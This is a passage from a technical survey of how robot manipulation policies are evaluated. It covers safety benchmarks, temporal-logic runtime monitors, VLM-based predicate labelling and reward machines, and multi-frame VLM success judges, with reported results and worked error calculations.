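Before training on these tasks, SmolVLA, a small policy, touched something relevant in 33.0% of episodes and broke a rule in 51.2% of those, for an overall violation rate of 16.8%. After training, it touched something relevant in 88.7% of episodes and broke a rule in a smaller share of those, 42.1%. Because it touched relevant things so much more often, its overall violation rate still more than doubled, to 37.3%.

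Peng and colleagues trained four policies on demonstrations that were both successful and safe. Each policy then made 600 attempts in scenes like those it had trained on:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 179 | 12 | 316 | 93 | 6.3% |
| π0 | 162 | 30 | 295 | 113 | 15.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 93 | 25 | 339 | 143 | 21.2% |
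| SmolVLA | 45 | 12 | 331 | 212 | 21.1% |

π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, in 192 and 191 episodes, so a ranking by success would call them a tie. But π0 had two and a half times as many unsafe successes.

The shares in the last column are much lower than SafeStage's 71%, partly because no policy broke a rule in the easy simulated tableware tasks, which supplied most of the successes. In the other five families, 12 of π0.5's 59 successes were unsafe, as were 30 of π0's 58, 25 of GR00T's 33 and 12 of SmolVLA's 13, so the weaker policies reached the goal mostly by unsafe routes.

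The team also included the safety rules in the instructions during both training and testing, which gives a policy a better chance to learn what they mean than adding them only at test time. In the jar tasks, this cut π0.5's unsafe failures from 26 to 13 out of 78 attempts, but its safe successes didn't increase, going from 21 to 19. In tasks with stacked objects, stating the rules in plain language made π0.5 less safe once it had touched something.

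Simulation poorly predicted how often a physical robot would break the rules. In a matching tableware scene with the target's appearance changed or the objects moved, simulated π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, all safely. The physical robot succeeded in 27 of 30, but 14 of those successes were unsafe. Across twelve such comparisons, simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.09). A person scored the physical episodes, so the change of judge may explain some of the gap.

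### Keeping a record of damage

OopsieVerse addresses a different weakness of simulators, which is that most objects in them can't break. A simulated robot can slam a door all day and leave no mark on it. Balaji and colleagues give every object a "health" value h, which starts at 100 and never recovers:

h(t) = h(t − 1) − (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage at step t)

Mechanical damage depends on the forces on each part of an object. The system adds up the forces that accompany a change in motion, as in a collision, and those that don't, as in squeezing, with a weight for each. Only the load above a threshold E does damage:

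mechanical damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

Fragile objects have a low E and a high Λ, so they break easily and quickly. Heat, cold and liquid have similar thresholds, and an object's health is that of its weakest part. People set these values by hand and they are approximate, but they preserve information that the end state would otherwise lose. For example, two microwave doors can be open at the same angle while one has a health of 100 and the other has a health of 30.

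Without further training, GR00T opened the microwave door in 92% of episodes and did so without damage in 4%. It turned on the stove in 88% and did so safely in 8%. These tasks were also meant to offer a tempting but harmful shortcut, so the rates have the same limitation as SafeStage's.

The test on a physical robot is easier to interpret, because people could see the harm. One policy learned from demonstrations recorded without any display of damage. The other's training data excluded every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made 20 attempts, half putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and half pouring water near a laptop. The first policy completed 70% of its attempts and the second 75%, a difference of one episode. But the first completed only 5% of its attempts safely, compared with 65% for the second. A judge that checked only for completion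 would have rated the two policies nearly equal, and would also have approved the harmful demonstrations the first policy learned from.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends an episode at once after any safety violation and counts it as a failure, so its success rate includes only safe successes. Operators in the physical tests by Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they stopped an episode that threatened to cause damage.

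This gives a single number that reckless behavior can't inflate, but it combines very different outcomes. Under this rule, π0's result in ManiGuard would be 162 successes and 438 failures, without showing that 30 of the failures had reached the goal and 295 had broken no rule. Cui and colleagues therefore also report how often a collision ended an episode. In their simplest set of tasks with obstacles on a table, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of episodes and collided in 2.7%. Most of its failures were not collisions, and the team describes robots that hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object.

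Stopping early also changes the final image. If the episode ends when the arm hits a bottle, the image comes from the moment of contact rather than from a tidy scene twenty seconds later. That should help a judge, but such images can be hard to read. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that VLMs rarely recognised the unsafe moment itself, possibly because of blur or a blocked view. Several of the tested set-ups did warn of a large proportion of the unsafe events beforehand, so the frames just before contact may be more useful than the last one.

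### Does the route matter if nothing broke?

If the robot carries the dumbbell over the glasses and none of them break, it's reasonable to ask what it did wrong. The owner wanted the dumbbell moved and has lost nothing. A rule against the shorter route makes the robot slower, and a strict enough rule can make it useless.

For some rules this objection is right. A robot that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm has done no harm, and a rate that counts the nudge as equal to a smashed glass says little. Fan and colleagues partly address this by grading each violation:

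severity = min(1, amount over the limit / (severe level − limit))

If the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. The score measures how far the robot exceeded a limit, but not how much harm it did.

The objection is much weaker when the robot was lucky. Suppose the gripper drops the dumbbell on 1% of the trips it makes over the glasses. A single trip will probably look fine, but the chance of at least one drop in 100 trips is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone deciding whether to keep using the policy needs to know this risk, and the final image shows only how one trip turned out.

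In Kim and colleagues' ordinary kitchen tasks, 41 of the 83 episodes with an unsafe event succeeded (49%), compared with 82% of the 437 episodes without one. This is some evidence that luck matters. An object that slips from the gripper may land on the target or miss it, and a judge of the end state approves only the slips that land on the target. The comparison doesn't prove that unsafe events caused the failures, since a difficult scene can make both more likely.

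Near misses can be informative even when the robot breaks no rule. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a safety margin q at every step, such as the gap to an obstacle minus the smallest gap allowed. A negative q is a violation, and a small positive q, below a threshold ε, puts the robot in a warning zone. The paper adds up a penalty for how deep the robot goes into that zone and counts the steps it spends there. If the smallest allowed gap is 5 cm and the warning zone extends to 8 cm, a robot that passes at 5.5 cm and one that keeps 12 cm away both succeed without a violation. Only the first is recorded as risky, and a slight error in its next attempt could cause a collision.

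Wear is another reason to look at the route, because small amounts of damage add up. In its training experiments, *OopsieVerse* counts a completion as safe only if every object's health stays above 95. A robot that takes 4 points off a door each time it opens it would pass every episode if the simulator restored the door in between. Damage to a real door would accumulate, and on the same scale the door would be ruined after 25 openings, even though each final image would look much like the one before.

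Whether the final image is enough depends on what the verdict is for. If the owner only wants to know whether the dumbbell has moved and the glasses are intact, a clear picture of both is enough. If a laboratory wants to add the episode to training data or let the policy run for a year, the route matters, because the policy will repeat it, and a risky route that spared the glasses once may break them another time.

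## Rules checked over the whole episode

To catch a robot that carries a dumbbell over a pair of glasses, a laboratory needs an exact rule about what the robot must not do along the way, and it must check every step against that rule. It can write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A program can then turn the rule into a monitor that checks each step.

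### Writing a rule about time

A rule starts from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the gripper is holding the can". Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds four operators for time:

- "Next p" means that p is true at the following step.
- "Always p" means that p is true from now until the episode ends.
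- "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step.
- "p until q" means that q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before then.

The operators can express both common definitions of success for stacking a cube. "Eventually (stacked)" is true even if the cube was in place only for a moment and then fell. "Eventually always (stacked)" requires the cube to be in place from some step until the end, which in a finite episode is equivalent to being in place at the last step. LTLf therefore covers end-state conditions as well as history conditions.

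Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, use LTLf to write ten templates for safe manipulation, which a program fills in with the objects of each task. Three of them read as follows, with an arrow for "if … then":

- always not (collision or bad contact): at no step may the robot hit something it shouldn't touch.
- always (grasped → (stable until released)): whenever the robot holds an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go.
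- always (contaminated → (no clean contact until sanitised)): after touching raw food, the robot may not touch anything clean until something has sanitised it.

A program can recognise a collision from a single step, but it needs a record of earlier contacts to check the contamination rule, because whether the gripper may touch a clean bowl depends on what it touched before.

"Until" causes trouble when an episode stops early. Read strictly, "stable until released" requires a release, so a robot that is still holding the can securely when time runs out has broken the rule. SafeManip and ManiGuard therefore use a weaker version:

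p weak-until q = (p until q) or (always p)

Peng and colleagues point out that under the strict version, even an idle robot could count as unsafe, because it would break "do not lift the jar until the lid is closed" by never closing the lid.

If a rule says something must "eventually" happen, a violation can't be confirmed until the episode ends. SafeManip sets deadlines instead. For example, an object must settle within five seconds of being released.

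### A monitor at work

A monitor for the grasp rule needs three states. It is in "waiting" while the robot holds nothing and in "holding" during a stable grasp. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there.

In this invented episode, a robot has to put a can on a plate:

| Step | What happens | Grasped | Stable | Released | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
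| 1 | The gripper approaches the can | No | – | No | Waiting |
| 2 | The gripper lifts the can | Yes | Yes | No | Holding |
| 3 | The can slips and tilts in the jaws | Yes | No | No | Violated |
| 4 | The gripper sets the can on the plate and lets go | No | – | Yes | Violated |

The can ends up where it should, but the monitor has already rejected the episode at step 3. Without the slip, the monitor would have returned to "waiting" at step 4, and the final image could have been identical.

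The monitor doesn't store the can's path or the time of the slip. It keeps only the distinction that the rule needs, which is whether a violation has occurred and, if not, whether a grasp is in progress. Peng and colleagues express this formally by pairing the physical state x_t with the monitor's state q_t. Together they determine whether the robot has broken a rule, without the rest of the history. A judge can use the same pair at the end of an episode:

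accept if o_T shows that the goal holds and q_T is not "violated"

This verdict is correct if the goal is visible and the monitor is accurate, even though it covers a history condition. The extra bit that recorded whether a can had passed over a glass was a monitor with two states. The saving can be large, since a 30-second episode at 20 steps a second has 600 steps, while the grasp monitor has only three states.

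A monitor with a fixed number of states can't check every rule. "Press the button exactly twice" needs only four states, for no presses, one, two and more than two. But "Press the button once for every drawer you checked" needs more states for every extra drawer, so the monitor can check it only if the number of drawers has a limit.

### Counting violations per opportunity

SafeManip appeared in May 2026 and was revised in September. Its ten templates cover eight categories: collisions, grasps, releases, contamination, starting an action in unsafe conditions, blocked doors and drawers, spills or other failed transfers, and reaching into enclosed spaces. Huang and colleagues turned the templates into 20 precise rules and applied them to 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO. They tested five policies on both benchmarks and two more on LIBERO only, with 50 episodes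 per task.

A monitor that stays in the "violated" state gives the same result whether the robot slips once or five times. SafeManip therefore pairs each rule with a recovery condition, such as an unstable grasp becoming stable again or ending. When the robot meets that condition, the program records the violation and its duration, then resets the monitor. In RoboCasa365 episodes with at least one contact-rule violation, the average was 3.1 to 4.5 violations per episode, depending on the policy.

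Raw counts favour a policy that does little, so Huang and colleagues divide by the number of opportunities:

violations per opportunity = V / N

V is the number of violations, and N is the number of times the rule applied, such as the number of grasps the robot began. Suppose one policy slips in 20 of 200 grasps and another in 4 of 20. The first has five times as many violations, but it grasps more reliably because its violation rate is 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the second. ManiGuard's rate among episodes with contact addresses the same problem, but SafeManip's measure also accounts for how much a robot does within an episode.

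When Huang and colleagues pool all the rules, the most frequent kinds of event dominate the rate of violations per opportunity. In one experiment, contacts and the starts of actions made up 88% of all opportunities, so the overall rate would hardly change if a policy became much worse at pouring. The owner of a kitchen may also care more about accidents per day than accidents per grasp. In this study, however, violations per opportunity and the share of episodes with a violation gave the same ranking of policies on both benchmarks.

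### What SafeManip found

Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of episodes on RoboCasa365 contained at least one violation, compared with 3% to 27% on LIBERO. LIBERO's tasks are shorter, and six of the 20 rules cannot apply there because its scenes contain no raw food, taps or push buttons.

Successful episodes had between 0.007 and 0.041 violations per opportunity, or about one for every 24 to 143 opportunities, depending on the policy and benchmark. Opportunities are common, with 8 to 19 per RoboCasa365 episode for the contact rule alone. Failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity, so success is some evidence of safer behaviour but far from proof.

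This pattern reversed on plating and serving tasks. Successful episodes had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 across all episodes. Huang and colleagues conclude that robots reached these goals through unsafe contact, though the averages alone don't establish that the contact helped.

Better training raised the success rate but did not reduce violations per opportunity. Three versions of GR00T N1.5 trained on different data had success rates from 17.8% to 54.7%, while their violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The most successful version was better at holding and releasing objects but worse at transferring food and liquids into containers, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall violation rate.

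The team also suggests, on weaker evidence, that the most capable policies can be the least safe. Among the five policies on RoboCasa365, the more successful ones tended to have more violations per opportunity, but the correlation was not statistically significant. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were clearly safer (r = −0.99).

### Estimating predicates from images

SafeManip's predicates and ManiGuard's monitors use exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which is why an operator had to score ManiGuard's physical episodes. A monitor on a real robot must estimate every predicate from cameras and other sensors. According to *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026), small errors about contact, grasp or release can change how a system interprets an action, and dropped frames particularly affect predicates about motion.

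In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a VLM labelled predicates correctly 86.7% of the time for a Franka arm with a camera in front of it, and 98.5% of the time for a two-armed Kuka robot with its own camera. The two experiments used different predicates, so the gap doesn't show which camera position is better.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare images instead of asking questions about them. A pretrained vision model turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. A predicate such as "not grasped" is true when the frame's embedding is within a threshold distance of a reference picture's embedding. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "always not grasped" therefore fails at the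 fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object.

On real recordings of five tasks, this method averaged an F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the VLM Qwen2-VL-2B. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) Qwen2-VL-2B is small and old, so the comparison is only weak evidence about current VLMs. The method got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes and failed in the fifth, where the phases looked too much alike.

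A system can also learn to recognise a broken rule without estimating separate predicates. In *TIMID*, Gallego, Salanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on videos of wheeled robots that had to visit a ball before visiting a toy lion. Each training video needed only one label, for whether the robots had broken this rule. But they trained a separate model for each type of mistake, whereas the same predicates can be used to check many rules.

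### Yes-or-no questions and a reward machine

RM-VLM, released in November 2026, uses a VLM to label the predicates and a state machine to keep track of the task. The machine is a reward machine, which resembles a monitor but also gives a reward when the robot makes the right transition. For "place the cube into the drawer", the machine could move from "locked" to "unlocked", "open" and finally "cube inside". Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, describe the following procedure:

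1. A language model turns the instruction into a list of predicates and a reward machine.
2. For each predicate, a VLM answers a question about recorded frames, such as "Is the drawer open?" It also receives one reference frame where the answer is yes and one where it is no.
3. A small classifier learns to reproduce the VLM's answers, because asking the VLM at every step would cost too much.
4. The answers move the machine from state to state, and the policy receives the resulting rewards along with the machine's current state.

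The VLM therefore doesn't have to infer earlier events from a single frame. Gemma-4-31B served as both models. It wrote machines equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, but the main experiments used the expert's machines to train the policies.

Parac and colleagues compared this with asking the VLM whether the whole task was complete and using the answer as the reward. The table gives the success rates of the trained policies in a grid world, a simulated 3D room and a simulated robot scene.

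| Task | VLM judges the whole task | RM-VLM | Same machine, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit the red, green, then blue triangle | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Room: pick up the red, green, then blue box | 20% | 74% | 75% |
| Robot: open the drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot: close both, then lock both | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer | 2% | 87% | 86% |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0% | 73% | 72% |

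The gaps are large, but they reflect more than how well each method judges an episode. RM-VLM's policies also received rewards for intermediate steps, and the machine's state gave them a memory of what they had done. Adding a progress score between transitions made little difference. The robot tasks are also a weak test of whether a method tracks history, since a clear final image could show whether the robot had reached each goal. Only the grid and room tasks depended much on the order of events.

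On the robot scene, the VLM correctly labelled whether the cube was in the drawer in 99.3% of frames, whether the drawer was open in 74.6%, and whether the window was fully open in 59.0%. Always answering "no" about the window would have been more accurate, at 63.9%, because the window was fully open in only 36.1% of frames.

These weak labels reduced success most in the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, where replacing them with perfect labels raised success from 53% to 97%. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% with RM-VLM's imperfect labels, so how much a labelling error hurts success also depends on how the policy learns from the reward.

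### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate classifier can ruin a monitor, because one false alarm is enough to move it to "violated" for good. Suppose the robot breaks no rule, each frame has a probability ε of producing a false alarm, and errors in different frames are independent. Over n frames,

chance of wrongly rejecting the episode = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

A 30-second episode has 600 frames at 20 frames a second, or 60 if the classifier receives only every tenth frame.

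| False alarms per frame | 60 frames | 600 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 1% | 45% | 99.8% |

A classifier that labels 99% of frames correctly would therefore reject almost every safe 30-second episode. To wrongly reject fewer than 5% of them, it would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one frame in 11,700.

The independence assumption is unrealistic for video, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Errors then come in runs, so fewer episodes contain an error than the formula predicts. Rejecting an episode only after alarms in three consecutive frames would cut wrong rejections from 99.8% to less than 0.1% if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%. This helps much less when errors come in runs, and it misses any real violation that lasts only one or two frames.

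Parac and colleagues tested the effect of independent errors by flipping correct labels at random in the grid world. In one task, the robot had to visit all six objects in a set order of colours. When the machine treated every label as correct, flipping 0.5% of labels put it in the wrong state in 15% of episodes. Flipping 2% did so in 46% of episodes, and flipping 5% in 75%.

Some wrong labels do no harm, because a machine reacts only to labels that matter in its current state. Recorded grid episodes averaged 47 steps, with five labels per step. At a flip rate of 0.5%, an episode of that length has a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong label, but the machine went wrong in only 15% of episodes.

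RM-VLM limits the damage from classifier errors by assigning a probability to each machine state instead of committing to one. It updates these probabilities using the classifier's known error rates and facts about the scene. Every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so the label "red" without a shape is suspicious. In a worked example where the robot must reach a red object, that label alone gives a 6% probability that it has done so. If the label "circle" appears too, the probability rises to 84%.

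With 2% of labels flipped in the six-object task, policies trained this way succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 55% when the machine treated every label as correct. On the robot task of opening the drawer and window, success rose from 59% to 98%. Part of that gain came from adding states to the machine so that a false "drawer open" label couldn't count before the drawer was unlocked.

The method needs a reasonable estimate of the error rates, which requires some episodes with correct labels. When Parac and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels but assumed a rate of 10%, the policy never succeeded.

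### What a monitor can miss

A monitor checks only the rules that someone wrote. A monitor with only the grasp rule would accept a robot that holds a can correctly while sweeping a glass off the table. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their benchmark, where "safe" means only that the robot broke none of the written rules in that episode.

The rule a program enforces can also be weaker than it sounds. In SafeManip, "no collision" means that no forbidden contact lasts more than 20 steps, or one second. The rule doesn't limit force, so a quick, hard knock doesn't break it, although its consequences might break another rule. The grasp rule compares the object's position in the gripper with its position one step earlier. A slip of 3 cm or more in one step breaks the rule, but a can that slides 10 cm over a second moves only half a centimetre per step and passes.

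The contamination rule applies "until sanitised", but RoboCasa365 has no action that sanitises a robot, so the rule effectively applies for the rest of the episode. Many of the tasks also start with raw food already touching boards and plates. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute these violations more to the benchmark than to the policies.

The team had to use judgment in setting the one-second tolerance, because the measured contact durations showed no natural gap between harmless touches and collisions. They chose the 90th percentile of those durations. A person then reviewed 100 of the monitor's verdicts on human demonstrations and agreed with all of them. Agreement fell to 75% when the tolerance was two seconds or more, while changing six other thresholds had no effect.

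This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms on careful human demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about how often it misses violations. The reviewer checked all 81 violations the monitor had flagged but only 19 of about 6,600 passes, and could see the monitor's reasoning while deciding.

With cameras, a violation can also fall between frames. If a slip lasts d seconds and the classifier receives one frame every Δ seconds, where d is shorter than Δ, the chance that a frame shows the slip is d/Δ. On the robot scene, RM-VLM's VLM labelled every tenth frame, and a program filled in the labels between them. That is reasonable for a drawer that stays open, but at 20 frames a second it would leave half a second between labelled frames, and a slip lasting a tenth of a second would be missed four times out of five.

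## What a sequence of frames adds

A monitor that detects slips needs closely spaced frames, because a slip can be over in a tenth of a second. Judges of task completion usually receive far fewer frames, often between four and a few dozen spread over the whole episode. Even a handful can help a lot. On laboratories and robots that were new to it, the judge RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.776 with the final frame alone and 0.890 with ten frames. But in another experiment, policies learned best when their judge received five frames, rather than only the final frame or the full video.

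### What earlier frames can show

The judge can compare the end state with the first frame, which is necessary for a task like "lower the heat" whenever the knob's starting position varies. If the arm hides an object at the end, a frame from the middle can show where the object is, as long as nothing moved in between.

Frames taken close together show the direction of motion, such as whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing. Some events, such as a dumbbell passing over a pair of glasses, appear only in frames taken while they happen.

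The number of frames a judge needs therefore depends on the condition. Two are enough for most change conditions, if they are the right two. Judging direction requires two frames a fraction of a second apart, and detecting an event that leaves no trace requires a frame taken while it happens. Ten frames spread over 30 seconds work well for comparing the end with the start, but poorly for catching brief events.

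*Robo2Process* (2026), a benchmark with 12 types of question about robot recordings, similarly distinguishes questions about the current state, such as whether the gripper is touching something, from questions about motion, order and progress. It puts the outcome of an attempt in the second group. This is stricter than necessary when the end state clearly defines success, but it suits real robot recordings, in which the last frame is often unclear.

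### Ten frames against one

RoboJev, which Chen released in October 2026, takes as input the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the final frame from each of any other cameras. It returns the probability that the task is complete when the episode ends.

Chen started from JEV-27B-VL, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on to its language component on 52,598 episodes, leaving the component that processes images unchanged. Some of the failures in the training data were created artificially by cutting a successful episode short or pairing a recording with the wrong instruction. For recordings from research datasets, a penalty kept RoboJev's answers close to those of the original model, to preserve what that model already did well.

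The comparison between one frame and ten used 459 episodes from eight groups of recordings that were not used in the robot training. The full input was ten frames from one camera, with no side views. The reduced input was in effect the last of those frames, so the comparison comes close to isolating the value of the earlier ones. RoboJev put about 22% of all pairs of a success and a failure in the wrong order with the final frame alone, and 11% with all ten frames.

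RoboJev was trained mostly on inputs with several frames, which may explain part of that gap. Chen also gives only the overall figure for the final frame, so it is unclear whether the earlier frames helped by showing the start, a better view or the motion.

The table gives results on the same 459 episodes for several models. (GPT-6.1 Sol answered for 458 of them.)

| Judge | Input | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
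|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Final frame | 0.776 | – |
| RoboJev | 10 frames | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 4 frames | 0.880 | 77.4% |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 10 frames | 0.900 | 79.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 0.865 | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 0.862 | 77.8% |
| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 0.818 | 59.8% |

Going from four frames to ten raised the original model's AUROC by only 0.020, and the wording of the prompt changed too. The first few extra frames therefore probably bring most of the benefit, although Chen doesn't report results for the same model with one, four and ten frames. Robometer received the most evidence but had the lowest AUROC of the judges given more than one frame. It has only 4 billion parameters, while RoboJev and JEV-27B-VL have 27 billion, so its low AUROC is weak evidence about whether video helps.

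The robot training made no clear difference on these unfamiliar recordings, where the original model did slightly better with the same ten frames. Training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on the small SO-101 arm, a type of robot that supplied part of the training data. For someone with a new robot, which frames they choose may matter more than whether they use the specialised model.

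A strong general model can also make up for having fewer frames. Chen kept two SO-101 tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, out of the robot training. On 80 episodes of these tasks, RoboJev reached 92.5% with ten frames and the final side views. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reached 96.3% with four frames, a difference of only three episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 matched RoboJev, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 88.8%.

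More frames don't help if the camera never recorded the evidence. Chen had a person label 200 clips that robot owners had shared online, one from each of 200 datasets, and in 65 of them the outcome was too unclear to label. RoboJev agreed with the person on 93.3% of the other 135, but that figure doesn't cover the 65 unclear clips. Some recordings never show the object or its target, and others stop too soon.

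### When more frames make a judge worse

The five-frame experiment comes from *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which measured how well policies learned from a judge's verdicts. Qwen3-VL-8B, the VLM that PROVE also uses, judged each episode once, at the end, and its yes-or-no verdict was the only reward. The two simulated tasks were pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box with its cover. Policies learned better when the judge received five evenly spaced frames than when it received only the final frame or the whole video.

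The result comes from five runs per setting, and the paper shows it as learning curves without exact figures. Policy performance is also an indirect measure of the judge, since a judge with harmless errors can train a better policy than a more accurate judge whose errors a policy can exploit. But the full video was not the only addition that made policies worse. They also did worse when the judge was given a recording of a successful demonstration as well, and when it had to explain its verdict in writing. The team suspects that long inputs make the task harder for the model.

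This seems to contradict the idea of a lowest possible error. The full video contains the five frames, and a judge with extra evidence can always ignore it and answer as before. If input B contains everything in input A, then

lowest possible error with B ≤ lowest possible error with A

But this inequality is about the best possible judge. A real model also makes mistakes of its own:

actual error = lowest possible error with its input + the model's excess error

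Extra frames can't raise the lowest possible error, but they can easily raise the error a model adds by misreading its input. In the example of the robot that must carry a can to a plate without passing over a glass, the lowest possible error on safe completion from the final image alone was 15%, which a model reaches if it reads the image perfectly. The full video reduces this bound to zero. If the model then misreads 20 videos in 100, its error rises to 20%, even though the video contains the information needed to judge every case correctly.

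The same example suggests that the best number of frames will change as models improve. A model with less excess error can get below 15% error, but only if it has the video. Five frames beat the full video for one fairly small VLM, but a stronger one might do better with the full video.

The inequality also assumes that the longer input contains the shorter one, which is often false in practice. A system may shrink each frame to fit more of them, and a 2 mm gap that was visible in a single sharp image can then disappear. Sampling frames at even intervals can also leave out the last frame, depending on how the program rounds. Neither case contradicts the inequality, because the judge has lost evidence as well as gained it.

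### Declaring success too early

A failed episode often contains a moment that looks like success, and a judge that sees more frames has more chances to mistake such a moment for success. The VLM in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* often judged a task successful when the robot had only picked up the object. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in models that score progress from video, which often give a failed attempt a high score because its movement resembles that of a successful one.

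The first paper measured the problem by cutting demonstrations short at every step, producing clips that ended either before or after the task was complete. In a task where the robot had to put a can in the right compartment, the VLM accepted all the clips that showed the task completed, but also 26.1% of those that ended too early.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts to learn:

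1. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a demonstration with the correct verdict for every frame, the judge's error rates and a few clips that it got wrong.
2. The second VLM writes a new instruction.
3. The judge tries the new instruction on all the clips. The system keeps it if this score goes up: share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of completed clips accepted.
4. After 100 rounds the search stops. The system runs ten such searches and uses the best instruction.

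Recognising real successes has a weight of only 0.01, so avoiding false ones matters far more. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that settled on such an instruction rarely found a better one, so the team ran several searches.

The winning instruction for the can required it to sit stably in a compartment in the final frame, with the gripper clear of it and no longer moving. False successes fell from 26.1% to zero, but the judge also accepted only 68.8% of the completed clips, down from 100%.

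The judge's balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84, yet policies trained on its new verdicts succeeded much more often than those trained on the old ones. A missed success deprives the policy of one useful example, while a false success rewards it for stopping at the pick-up. Readers should still treat the zero with caution, because the team measured it on the same three demonstrations it had used to choose the instruction. A test on a physical robot is more convincing. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the new instruction had a 20% higher success rate than the one trained with the original.

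All eleven of the team's published instructions tell the judge to decide by the last frame, and several tell it to ignore earlier motion. This is partly because the prompt for the second VLM defines success as completion in the last frame. Even so, it suggests a sensible way to judge end-state conditions, in which earlier frames help the judge interpret the last one but don't count as evidence that the goal holds.

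The search can also learn incidental details from the few demonstrations it uses. One of its instructions for closing the box required lifting the closed box off the table, which isn't part of the task.

### Pairs, collages and video

The shortest sequence is a pair of images, one from before the robot acts and one from after. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM of the same name, with 8 billion parameters, to judge each step of a task from such pairs. The model encodes each image separately, whereas several earlier detectors, including I-FailSense, tile the images into one large picture, which can lose fine detail.

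The team altered successful recordings to get enough failures for training, and two of its methods depend on the order of the images. One uses the start image as the end image too, so nothing changes and the attempt counts as a failure. The other swaps the two images and changes "open drawer" to "close drawer", which produces another successful example. A model that looked only at the arm's pose, or only at whether the scene seemed tidy, would do badly on examples like these.

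Guardian correctly judged 86%, 77% and 85% of attempted steps on three sets of recordings it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. I-FailSense scored 76%, 55% and 58% after Pacaud and colleagues trained it on their own data. Its lower scores fit the idea that tiling reduces accuracy, but I-FailSense is also a smaller model and doesn't reason in writing before it answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

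Liu and colleagues built the system PRIMO R1 to correct the overrating of failed attempts. It receives an image of the start, then the video, then an image of the current state, and estimates progress from 0 to 100. The two stills clearly mark where the episode began and where it stands now. In the team's own comparison, accurate estimates depended on having the video and both stills.

PRIMO R1 scored 67.0% and Guardian scored 86% on a set of failures called RoboFail, but these scores don't show that pairs work better than video. The two tests can't have been equally hard, because GPT-4o scored 80% in Guardian's and less than 67% in PRIMO R1's. PRIMO R1 had also learned to estimate progress and had no training in detecting failures.

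*The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale, compares formats more directly. The researchers gave Gemini models short clips of people and robots handling objects and asked for captions with the right action, object and destination. Captioning differs from success detection, but both require working out what happened to which object.

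| Input | Acceptable captions |
|---|---|
| Video clip | 28.7% |
| One grid of frames from the clip | 49.2% |
| Grids from before, during and after the action, with close-ups of the hands | 61.0% |
| The same grids and close-ups, plus the video clip | 58.5% |

The grids in the third row include moments outside the clip, so their lead over plain video comes partly from extra information. The last row is a better test because it adds video to an input that already worked. Adding the video corrected 103 captions and spoiled 161. In 17 cases the model described the wrong moment, such as someone picking up a knife when the correct caption described putting it in an organiser. A judge that declares success at the pick-up makes the reverse mistake, taking the beginning of an action for its end.

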